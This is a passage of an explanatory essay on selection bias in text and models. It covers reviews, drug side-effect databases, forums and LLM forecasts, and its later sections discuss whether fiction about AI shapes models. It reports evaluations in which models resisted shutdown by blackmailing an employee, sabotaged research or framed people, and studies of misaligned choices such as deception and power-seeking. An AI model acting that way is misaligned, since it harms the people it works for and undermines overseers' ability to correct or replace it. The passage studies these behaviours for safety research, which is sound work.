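The models may instead pull all scores towards the middle, as people do with causes of death. A model with little information about a country may choose moderate answers, and at least one of the survey questions offers "No opinion", which counts as 50. Any imperfect rater would produce some of this pattern. If a model's ratings were as spread out as the experts' and had a correlation of 0.8 with them, the gap would change by −0.2 per index point, about the same as for ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Falcon's ratings look especially compressed, since a 70-point difference on the index becomes a 23-point difference in its ratings.

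Pulling scores towards 50 cannot be the whole explanation, because it would make the least free countries look better than they are. Falcon does rate countries below about 31 on the index too generously, but ChatGPT rates even the least free ones too harshly. The reporting explanation has the same problem, because censorship should also make unfree countries look better. Some general harshness must also be involved, perhaps because bad news gets more attention everywhere, and either explanation fits the results once that harshness is added.

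One way to separate these explanations would be to ask the same models about something that free countries don't document more critically than others do, such as rainfall. If the models compressed those scores just as much, censorship would explain little of the compression. A more direct test would be to compare countries with equal index scores but different amounts of critical reporting.

The results also depend on who built the model. The Chinese model DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index, while Gemini and Falcon rated it below. Developers may use different training text or later train their models to answer differently, so the ratings reflect more than the world's news. The study tested models from early 2025 or before, used only one index, and did not systematically vary the wording of the questions.

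### Forecasting wars that few people write about

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked whether uneven news coverage affects predictions about armed conflict. She divided the number of English-language news articles about each of 22 countries by the number of violent events and protests recorded there between January 2020 and February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold difference in the unrounded figures.

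She then gave Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths from fighting would rise to more than 130% of their recent level. The test had 30 periods for each country, 660 in all, and deaths rose that much in 132 of them. In the seven countries with the least coverage per event, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in 53. In the four countries with the most coverage per event, GPT-4o never predicted escalation, though it happened in five cases.

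Nemkova concludes that the models categorize countries instead of forecasting. Her country-level results for Llama support this, since they imply that it gave the same answer for all 30 periods in 18 of the 22 countries ("yes" for 13 and "no" for 5).

However, a model given only a name and a date has little basis for changing its answer from month to month. Nemkova compared the models with a simple statistical formula, which scored higher overall. On F1, a measure that rewards catching escalations and penalizes false alarms, the formula scored 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33. But the formula had been fitted to earlier months from the same countries, and it used data on recent deaths and trends that the models were not given.

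In a second test, Nemkova gave the models the number of violent events and protests in three earlier months. Llama's score fell to 0.25 and GPT-4o's fell to 0.17. This is better evidence that the models use such information badly, though they still had no death counts and nothing from the most recent weeks.

The link with media coverage is weaker still. Nemkova's measure divides coverage by conflict events, so a peaceful country in the news for other reasons counts as heavily covered. Two of the four countries in her top group are Poland and Belarus, which had almost no armed conflict and no escalations in the test. GPT-4o's constant "no" was correct in 115 of that group's 120 cases. A model that predicted escalation only in places known for war would produce much the same pattern even if every conflict had equal coverage.

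Nemkova acknowledges that she cannot show that coverage caused the models' behavior, since she had no access to their training data. She argues against one alternative explanation, that poor event data make neglected conflicts harder to forecast, because the formula did about as well on those conflicts as on others. But this doesn't rule out that the models were responding to a country's reputation for violence. Llama predicted escalation in every period for Myanmar, but also for Ukraine, which has the most articles in the data, and Israel, which has the most articles per event.

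## What do reviews, complaints and side-effect reports leave out?

Reviews, complaints and side-effect reports come from people who decide to write about their own experience, rather than from editors who choose which people and events to cover. A hotel stay enters the record only if the guest reviews it, and guests are more likely to do so after a very good or very bad stay.

### Why star ratings look like a J

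On many shopping sites, most ratings are five stars, fewer are one star, and very few are in between, so a bar chart of the ratings looks roughly like the letter J. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) describes two causes that Hu and colleagues had analyzed. People who expect to like a product are more likely to buy it, so many potential critics never buy it. Customers with moderate opinions are also less likely to write a review than those with extreme ones.

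Moderate customers may stay silent, but the same shape could appear if customers really loved or hated most products, so Hu and colleagues ran an experiment in which everyone rated the same music CD. The ratings had a single peak, with only 3% giving five stars and 7% giving one. On Amazon, the same CD's ratings formed a J and had a higher average. The experiment removed both causes at once, because the participants had chosen neither to buy the CD nor to review it.

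In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) isolated the second cause. They asked some students to review the last restaurant they had visited, and others to review one they had already reviewed or would be most likely to review. The first group's ratings peaked at four stars, while the second group's ratings clustered at the extremes. Both groups had picked where to eat, so the choice of restaurant can't explain the difference. Students who reviewed books showed the same pattern.

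Ratings don't follow the J shape on every platform. Schoenmueller and colleagues collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and measured the share of ratings in the top or bottom fifth of the scale. This share would be 40% if every rating were equally common. It was above 40% on more than two thirds of the platforms, including Amazon, but below 30% on RateBeer, MovieLens and Netflix. Ratings were less extreme on platforms where each person reviewed many things. The number of reviews per person accounted for 39% of the variation between platforms.

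The same research contains a real example of explaining away. Schoenmueller and colleagues compared Yelp reviews of the same restaurants and found that 57% of ratings from infrequent reviewers were one or five stars, versus 36% of those from frequent reviewers (an odds ratio of 2.3). People may write a review because they review nearly everything or because the meal was remarkable, so among published reviews, those by people who seldom post are more likely to describe a remarkable meal. Someone who read only the reviews might conclude that infrequent reviewers have remarkable meals more often. Frequent reviewers may also be harder to impress, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

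Self-selection may also make average ratings less useful. For 150 films, critics' scores had a correlation of 0.79 with average ratings on IMDb, where reviewers had written an average of 367 reviews each. The correlation was 0.37 on Amazon, where reviewers had written an average of four. The sites differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### What changes when a company asks for reviews

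The best evidence on customers who don't post reviews comes from a hotel group that collected private ratings from its guests. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, studied 389,789 guests who had rated their stay out of 10 in this way. The hotel group had asked a random quarter of them to post a public review as well. The table shows the chance of posting at three private ratings, as implied by Karaman's estimates.

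| Private rating | Guests not asked for a review | Guests asked for a review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.46% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.23% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.60% | 60% |

Among guests who weren't asked for a review, the unhappiest were about six times as likely to post one as those who gave a 7, compared with 1.6 times as likely among guests who were asked. Very dissatisfied guests, those who gave 4 or less, made up 5% of the guests who weren't asked but 10% of the reviewers in that group.

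Asking guests for reviews improved the distribution of ratings but did not correct the average. In Karaman's simulation of a typical hotel, the true average was 4.41 out of 5. The average public rating was 4.51 if the hotel asked everyone and 4.49 if it asked nobody. Unhappy guests were the most likely to write unprompted, but there were so many more delighted guests that their extra reviews still pulled the average up. The "true" average itself covers only guests who answered the satisfaction survey, and they may differ from those who ignored it.

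Some reviewers also changed their ratings before posting them. Guests who posted without being asked saw the hotel's existing reviews first. Of those who had privately given a 2 out of 10, equivalent to one star, 40% publicly gave more than one star, compared with only 4% of such guests who responded to a request. Karaman found that unprompted reviewers tended to move their ratings towards the existing average, which happened to make the overall distribution more representative. Requests also moved some complaints away from TripAdvisor, where hotels received fewer one-star reviews after they started asking for reviews on the company's own site.

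Asking for reviews can also affect who writes them. In October 2019, the game store Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Players who gave up in the first hour would not see this prompt. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 21.6 million reviews of 315 games in *Ask More, Hear Less*. After the change, players just above the three-hour mark left 4.25 times as many reviews as players just below it. The gap between the two groups' shares of positive reviews also grew by 6.6 percentage points.

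The prompted reviews responded less to changes in a game. Chen and colleagues measured changing opinion by the reviews written in the first two hours of play. Before the prompt was introduced, when the positive share of those early reviews fell by 10 points, the positive share of reviews written just after the three-hour mark fell by about 7.3 points. After the prompt was introduced, it fell by only 1.8 points. For reviews written just before the mark, the corresponding falls were 8.1 and 6.4 points.

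Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the larger number of reviews, they found no clear loss in how well the reviews tracked changes in early opinion. Having more reviews reduces random variation, so a smaller change in scores can be just as meaningful. But someone who judged the new scores by the old standard would miss many downturns.

Paying for reviews also changes who writes them, though this doesn't always help. Sterner describes an experiment on Airbnb that offered coupons for reviewing properties with no reviews. The coupons produced more reviews, but these were more negative than usual and less informative about the quality of the stay.

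### Counting side effects without counting patients

Clinical trials can miss rare or delayed side effects, so regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale. Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura (2025), in *Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis*, describe databases of reports from health professionals and patients who suspect that a drug caused harm. One of the best known is FAERS, run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

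For a case to enter such a database, someone has to take a drug, become ill, suspect the drug and send a report. Most cases are left out because no one suspects the drug or no one sends a report. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* cites an estimate that about 6% of adverse events are reported, and notes that the FDA does not validate individual reports before adding them.

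The database also has no count of people who took the drug without trouble. Analysts have to estimate the number of users mostly from sales data, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. They also don't know how many cases went unreported. A hundred reports could come from 100 cases among a million users or from 2,000 cases among 50,000 users.

Analysts therefore compare reports with other reports. They sort the whole database into four groups:

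| | Drug of interest | All other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of the event of interest | a | b |
| Reports of other events | c | d |

The reporting odds ratio is

(a / c) / (b / d) = (a × d) / (b × c)

It is above 1 if the event makes up a larger part of the reports for this drug than for other drugs. The 95% confidence interval is

exp[ln(reporting odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

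*Drug-induced QT prolongation and torsade de pointes* uses a common rule, under which the result counts as a signal if there are at least three reports of the pair and the lower end of the interval is above 1.

The reporting odds ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people take a drug, but everyone it counts has a suspected side effect. So a drug that doubled the rate of every side effect would have a reporting odds ratio of 1 for each of them.

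### How publicity creates a signal

Suppose a drug has no special connection with an event, and 1% of suspected side effects get reported. A news story then links the drug to the event, which raises the reporting rate for that pair to 5%.

| | Cases in the world | Reports before the story | Reports after the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug, this event | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| This drug, other events | 9,000 | 90 | 90 |
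| Other drugs, this event | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other drugs, other events | 900,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Before the story, the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.9, so there is no signal. Afterwards, it runs from 3.5 to 7.1, well above the threshold, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. The interval allows for chance but not for a change in who reports.

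The false signal appears because the publicity is about this drug and this event together. The ratio would have stayed at 1 if the story had made people five times as likely to report any side effect of this drug, or to report this event with any drug.

Hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and autoimmune disease, received enormous publicity during the COVID-19 pandemic, and reports linking it with pemphigus, a blistering disease, increased. The hydroxychloroquine study argues that publicity is an unlikely explanation because only a single case report, from 2006, had linked the two before. Publicity about the drug in general should have increased reports of its other side effects too. But the pandemic also changed who took the drug, which could have altered the mix of side effects.

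### The known distortions

Pharmacologists call the effect of publicity notoriety bias. It can spread to similar drugs, which *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls a spillover effect. The same paper describes masking, in which reports about other drugs hide a side effect. Suppose the drug in the table did cause the event and had 30 reports of it instead of 10, giving a reporting odds ratio of 3. If another drug attracted 2,000 more reports of the same event, b would rise from 1,000 to 3,000 and the ratio would fall to 1.

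The Weber effect is a rise in side-effect reports soon after a drug goes on sale, followed by a decline. It makes a new drug look more dangerous than an old one to anyone who counts reports. If reports of all the drug's side effects decline at the same rate, its reporting odds ratios hardly change, but they can change a lot if doctors tire of reporting familiar side effects and keep reporting surprising ones.

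Reports of a side effect can increase after a warning or an important publication, even before anyone has established a link to the drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* illustrates this notoriety bias with heart failure in people taking DPP-4 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs. Attention inflated the signal in this case, but that doesn't prove that the drugs are safe for the heart.

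Attention can also inflate reports of a danger that is real. When the cholesterol-lowering statin cerivastatin left the market in 2001, regulators and doctors already knew that statins could cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle. The guide to disproportionality analyses describes a "ripple effect" on reports about other statins. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* says that reports of rhabdomyolysis in France more than doubled after the 2001 warnings, and suggests that such increases may come from doctors learning what to look for.

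Defenders of these databases reply that the databases are meant to raise hypotheses. *Integrated pharmacovigilance assessment of drug-associated cholangitis*, for example, treats its signals as "hypothesis-generating observations rather than evidence of causal relationships". Some false alarms are acceptable in a screening tool if researchers investigate them before acting. According to the guide, recent studies have also found that notoriety bias matters less for detecting signals than people once thought.

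There is some evidence that the signals track real risks. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a study by Macia-Martinez and colleagues of 15 pairs of drugs and side effects, in which the strength of the signals correlated with the risks found in observational studies. But the researchers chose pairs that already had strong evidence behind them, so the study reveals little about how often a new signal is false.

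### Complaint and support forums

A support forum is missing the same denominator. The number of threads depends on how many people have a problem and how willing they are to post about it.

Suppose two phone models each have 100,000 owners, 5% of whom have a battery fault. Enthusiasts buy the first model and report 10% of their faults on a forum, while owners of the second report 1%. The forum then has 500 battery threads about the first model and 50 about the second. Someone who counted threads would wrongly conclude that the first model's battery is ten times as likely to fail.

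Comparing each phone's battery threads with its other threads solves this problem, as it does for drugs. Battery faults make up 20% of the threads about each phone, so the odds ratio is 1. But suppose the enthusiasts usually replace faulty batteries themselves and post about only 2% of those faults. Their phone then has 100 battery threads and 2,000 others, while the second phone still has 50 and 200. The odds ratio falls to 0.2, and the first phone seems to have the better battery.

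Researchers can rarely compare the people who post on a forum with everyone who could have posted, but they can for some academic conferences, which publish results for all submissions. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (Zhu, Yin and Zhang, 2025) compared such results with what researchers wrote about their own papers on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. On average, the conferences accepted 30% of papers, but the acceptance rate among researchers who posted their result was 57% on Reddit and 63% on Zhihu. These averages imply that researchers were roughly three to four times as likely to post an acceptance as a rejection.

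The rejected authors who posted also had unusually high review scores, with an average in the top 1% to 20% of scores for all rejected papers, depending on the conference and site. Zhu and colleagues call these authors complainers, because a high score gives an author more reason to feel that the rejection was unfair. Accepted authors who posted had average scores close to those of all accepted papers.

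Acceptance and a high score can each prompt an author to post on the forums, so selection weakens the link between them. The gap in scores between accepted and rejected papers is smaller on the forums than at the conferences. A reader of the forums would therefore underestimate how much acceptance depends on reviewers' scores.

People also turn to forums when they are uncertain. Among authors who posted without giving a decision, scores clustered near the level needed for acceptance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these authors had more reason to seek advice than authors who could guess the outcome. Technical support forums probably overrepresent difficult problems too, because people who find the answer in the manual don't need to ask.

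### Do language models inherit these patterns?

Karaman, Chen and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues studied what people wrote, not what language models learned from it. Their results give reason to expect that a model trained on such text will associate hotel stays with strong opinions, or underestimate how much scores matter at conferences, but they are not direct evidence that any model does.

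As with the colors of bananas, a model could learn both how reviewers write and what most guests think. A researcher could test whether it has learned what most guests think by comparing its answers with the hotel group's private ratings, which include scores from guests who never posted a review.

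## Do stories and news about AI change how a model plays an AI?

Novelists and reporters have little reason to write about a company that replaces an AI system without trouble, because stories need conflict or an incident. Text about AI therefore probably overrepresents systems that lie, rebel or fail. This is narrative selection, in which a case enters the record because it makes a story. It could affect language models directly, because they learn what AIs are like partly from this text and developers train them to play an AI assistant.

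### How the record could link shutdown with rebellion

Suppose companies run 100,000 AI systems. In a given year they replace 10% of them, and 1% do something harmful. The rate of harm is the same whether or not anyone plans to replace the system.

| | Systems | Chance that someone writes about it | Systems in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither replaced nor harmful | 89,100 | 0.1% | 89 |
| Replaced only | 9,900 | 0.1% | 10 |
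| Harmful only | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Both | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In the record, 83% of the replaced systems did something harmful, compared with 34% of the others. Most of the error is that harm appears far too often in both groups. The gap between the groups is collider bias. The selection odds ratio is 10, because a story about a harmful system that is about to be replaced is much better than one with only the harm or only the replacement.

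This arithmetic fits news better than fiction. A novelist invents the shutdown and the rebellion together instead of sampling from real shutdowns, so the novel has no true rate to distort. But someone who applied the novel's pattern to real offices would still make the same mistake.

Writers also select the details inside a story. Chekhov's gun is the principle that a gun shown early in a play should go off later. Similarly, a secret love affair in a thriller usually matters to the plot, much as mentioning a banana's color is evidence that the color matters. Real inboxes contain many secrets that lead to nothing. A prompt that combines an AI, a planned shutdown and a compromising secret therefore resembles documents written because something went wrong.

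### Working out what kind of document it is

Hubinger and colleagues, who described the route from the world to the training corpus as a kind of camera, argue that a good predictor has to infer what produced the text it sees. From a prompt, it can conclude only that certain words appeared, not that the events they describe took place. Their example is a document titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious work or an April Fools' joke. The two would continue very differently, so the predictor has to weigh how likely each is.

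The inference can be quick. Suppose that 1% of documents about a company's AI are fiction. A planned shutdown appears in 20% of the fiction and 2% of the other documents, and a compromising secret appears in 30% of the fiction and 0.1% of the rest. If the two details are independent within each kind of document, a text with both has odds of fiction of

(1/99) × (20/2) × (30/0.1) ≈ 30

or a probability of about 97%. If the AI resorts to blackmail in half of such stories and in 1% of such factual documents, the predictor should give blackmail a probability of 48%. It can do so without any general tendency to expect bad behavior from AIs.

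Hubinger and colleagues consider confusion with fiction a fairly minor problem, since a prompt could settle it with more evidence, such as the document's web address and date or reports of the same event from other sources. They worry more about a predictor that concludes it is predicting another AI system. When they had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, the article ended by stating that "an AI writer" had written it. They also argue that a model could predict how a dangerous AI would behave without having seen an example, so deleting stories about such AIs would not remove the risk. They are less certain that a model still works as a predictor after post-training.

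*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) provides direct evidence that the kind of story used to frame a task changes what models do. The researchers built three text games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. Each had the same four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. Three models played 1,890 sessions in total, with prompts that gave them one of ten personalities.

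The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. All three models talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the theft game. These habits were often poor tactics. In two of the three models, disease-game sessions with more talking were less successful, as were theft-game sessions with more testing.

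Wang and colleagues attribute the habits to stereotypes in the training text, such as detectives who rely on forensics, but they did not examine that text. The games also differed slightly in how many characters and documents they had, and none was about an AI's own conduct. Still, the experiment shows that a model can act differently when only the story around a decision changes.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

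Training models on different amounts of text about AI tests its influence more directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One got ordinary web text, and another got the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These were news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction that described AIs behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

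The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers or users intend. It might involve deceiving people, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbook chapters that the researchers had not used to write any documents.

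| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose misaligned actions less often. A model that was simply ignorant about AI would guess at random and score about 50%, so ignorance alone does not explain this. But the filter removed neutral and favorable text along with the stories about evil machines, so the result does not show which kind of text was responsible.

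All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training.

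The comparison has good controls. The researchers repeated every question in eight formats, reversing the order of the answers in half of them, and the improvement carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. But they trained each model only once, because training is expensive. They also tested only single choices between two written options, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use.

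The documents also resembled the test. On average, each covered scenario had about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and made the right choice. The textbook scenarios were new, but they involved the same kinds of risk and used the same two-choice format. A model could do well on the test by learning what AIs are supposed to do in safety dilemmas, without forming a better general picture of AIs.

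An experiment with fiction supports this narrower reading. Tice and colleagues added old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The novels reduced misaligned choices far less than the targeted documents did, even though they totaled about 880 million tokens. The researchers point out that much of a novel's text is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from an adventure story to a decision about its own shutdown.

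### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a more dramatic failure in larger models. In one test, a model that could read and send email for a fictional company learned that the company planned to wipe it and that an employee who could stop this was having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of the research, reports that earlier models sometimes resorted to blackmail, at a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. The Next Web (2026) notes that the simulation was deliberately constrained, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail anyone in normal use.

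Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compare three possible causes of such behavior in the longer version of *Teaching Claude Why*. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident. Other training, such as for general capabilities, might have produced it as a side effect. Or safety training might have left gaps, so that the model fell back on its pretraining in unfamiliar situations. They conclude that gaps were largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act on its own.

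They also propose that Claude treated the prompt as the start of "a dramatic story" and fell back on behaving as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They think it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction.

Several kinds of training reduced the bad behavior. The first three rows of the table give the average for Claude Sonnet 4 over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers blackmail alone and has a different baseline.

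| Added training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of an AI declining similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the AI also reasons about its values | 22% | 3% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories about admirable AIs | 65% | 19% |

The constitution is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's reasoning and emotions. None were about blackmail or the other tests. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. This is a better result for fiction than Tice and colleagues got, perhaps because the models were more capable or because the stories centered on the AI's decisions.

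The effect of the documents also persisted through some reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good responses. Models that behaved better before this stage still behaved better after it. According to the short account, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the post's publication in May 2026 scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score means less than it seems to, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had similar training and a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

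### A remedy does not identify the cause

These results are strong evidence about how to reduce the behavior but weaker evidence about what caused it. Chats with advice for users contained no stories about AI, yet 3 million tokens of them worked better than the far larger set of refusals. That doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because it had read too little advice. Likewise, the success of stories about good AIs doesn't show that stories about bad AIs caused the problem. To show that, Anthropic would have had to remove the stories about bad AIs from pretraining and repeat the test.

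Two of its other experiments give more direct evidence about the cause. In the first, researchers ran a smaller version of the post-training on a smaller model, which barely reduced the misbehavior. This suggests that the model already had the tendency before post-training and that the safety training failed to remove it. But the run concentrated on safety data, and the reinforcement learning described above used only tasks that target harmlessness, so neither could show much about a side effect of training on tasks such as coding.

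In the second experiment, researchers changed the name of the AI in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still high under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think an unfamiliar name separates the model from the character that safety training had shaped. The result fits that explanation, but an unfamiliar name may also make a prompt look more like fiction. The test doesn't distinguish between these effects or show that the model's fallback behavior came from stories about AI.

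Anthropic nevertheless wrote on social media that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay published on a discussion forum, argues that the research does not establish this. Hyperstition is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The essay accepts that pretraining affects how models behave, and it favors leaving some stories about evil AIs out of the training data.

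In the discussion below the essay, its author gives two other explanations that fit the same data. The model may have combined the obvious plot devices in the prompt with what it had read about human blackmailers, and played an employee about to lose his job. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive to seek power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the tendency. A defender of Anthropic replies that the stories show that pretraining matters, and that a remedy stronger than the original cause need not be evidence against that cause. Both points are fair, but they support a claim about pretraining in general more than one about evil AIs.

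The essay also disputes how much this matters for future systems. It argues that a very capable AI with the wrong goals could work out for itself that power is useful, without getting the idea from fiction. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Anthropic tested AIs that capable.

### Stories about people can be enough

The suggestion about human blackmailers has some experimental support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained further on short stories with no AI characters. In one experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories featured a helpful person who began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on the harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

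Models copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones. When the two had different verbal quirks, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows, the assistant picked up the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of tests and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers swapped the quirks between characters to check that one wasn't just easier to learn. If pretraining works similarly, an assistant might learn more from stories about a capable, polite employee who turns to blackmail than from stories about an openly murderous robot.

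This fits the persona selection model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes that model as the proposal that a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them. However, the quirks in *Story Imprinting* came from small sets of stories introduced late in training. The experiments show that human characters can influence an assistant, but not that they caused Claude's behavior.

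### Which explanation does each experiment test?

Three explanations for the blackmail are easy to confuse. The model may imitate the way text most often portrays AIs, it may infer from the prompt that it is in a story and continue the plot, or its safety training may have failed to cover the situation. Gaps in safety training explain why a bad tendency survived, but not where it came from, so the third explanation is compatible with either of the first two.

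The experiment by Tice and colleagues is the best test of imitation because it changed the training text and kept the questions the same. It shows the mix of portrayals can affect how a model plays an AI, at least in small models. But the result for added documents about misaligned AI is weak, with an increase of 6 points on the covered scenarios and no increase on the others.

To test whether a model is making inferences from a story-like prompt, researchers need to change the prompt instead and keep the model the same. Wang and colleagues did this for investigation games, but Anthropic's posts describe only the change of name. A sharper test would add hundreds of dull emails to the inbox, along with a few other secrets unrelated to the shutdown. If blackmail became much rarer, the neatness of the original plot was probably part of the cause, though the model might also overlook the affair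 among so many emails. Another version could replace the AI with a human employee facing dismissal and ask the model what happens next. If it predicted blackmail just as often, portrayals of AI would not be needed to explain the blackmail. Stating in the prompt that the events are real might not help, because plenty of fiction does that too.

The evidence that gaps in safety training affect behavior is stronger, because Anthropic could fill the gaps and watch the behavior change. Even adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises made models improve slightly faster on the tests, though the tools were of no use in those exercises.

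*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that what a model had read about AIs governed its choices mainly when later training left the matter open. The researchers trained models on documents about AI dispatchers in an invented shipping business who chose crews according to a charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favored the lowest price, it followed the charter 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter when asked.

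This partly answers an objection in *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) that post-training changes a model so much that its behavior is hard to trace to storytelling in the original corpus. The influence of such text can survive post-training, but it may not. Baines and colleagues cite work from OpenAI in which the effects of similar documents tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, whereas Anthropic found that the effects lasted. The two companies used different models, documents and training, so the results need not conflict.

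Collider bias could explain only part of why a model misbehaves when it plays an AI. If the model expects AIs to misbehave because text so often shows them doing so, it has learned a wrong frequency rather than a spurious correlation. Gaps in safety training could also contribute, and they have nothing to do with the selection of text. Collider bias would contribute if selection had linked misbehavior to particular circumstances, such as a planned shutdown, and the model had learned that link. It would then be more likely to misbehave when a prompt mentioned a shutdown.

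None of these experiments isolates that effect. Anthropic's stories reduced blackmail without being about blackmail, so they probably changed what the model expected of AIs in general. A test of collider bias would need two training sets with equal numbers of shutdowns and equal numbers of misbehaving AIs. In one set, most of the misbehavior would happen in stories about shutdowns, and in the other it would be spread evenly across all the stories. If a model trained on the first set misbehaved more than one trained on the second when facing a shutdown, but not otherwise, it would have learned the link between shutdowns and misbehavior.

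## Does asking for an expert or truthful answer select better sources?

People sometimes add words such as "written by a leading expert" to a prompt to get a better answer from a language model. If the model predicts how a text will continue, and text by experts is more accurate than other text, a prompt that looks like the start of an expert's document should get a more accurate continuation.

A label can change what kind of document a model writes. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, after a research group in the field, the model wrote a report claiming a full solution. But they point out that the model was predicting an article that claims to solve the problem, not necessarily making its best attempt to solve it.

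### When a claim of expertise counts against a document

Writers tend to leave out what readers already assume, such as that bananas are yellow, so reliable authors often don't say that they are reliable. A paper in a medical journal doesn't need to call its author a leading expert, but an advertisement for a diet may well do so.

Suppose that 20% of documents are reliable, and that 5% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones claim expertise. Out of 1,000 documents, 10 reliable ones and 80 unreliable ones make the claim. Only 10 in 90, or 11%, of the documents that claim expertise are reliable, so the claim has nearly halved the chance of reliability. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

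odds after the claim = odds before × (share of reliable documents that make it / share of unreliable documents that make it)

= (20/80) × (5/10) = 1/8

A claim of expertise or truthfulness helps identify reliable documents only if it appears more often in them than in unreliable ones. If 20% of documents were reliable, and the claim appeared in 15% of those and 5% of the rest, about 43% of the documents containing it would be reliable.

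These shares are invented, but *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) reports real counts for a related kind of claim. It covers expressions of certainty and uncertainty on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Phrases such as "I'm sure" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Phrases such as "maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. Given equal amounts of both kinds of text, answers would contain 27% of the expressions of certainty and 66% of the expressions of uncertainty. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people offering help politely wrote "I think".

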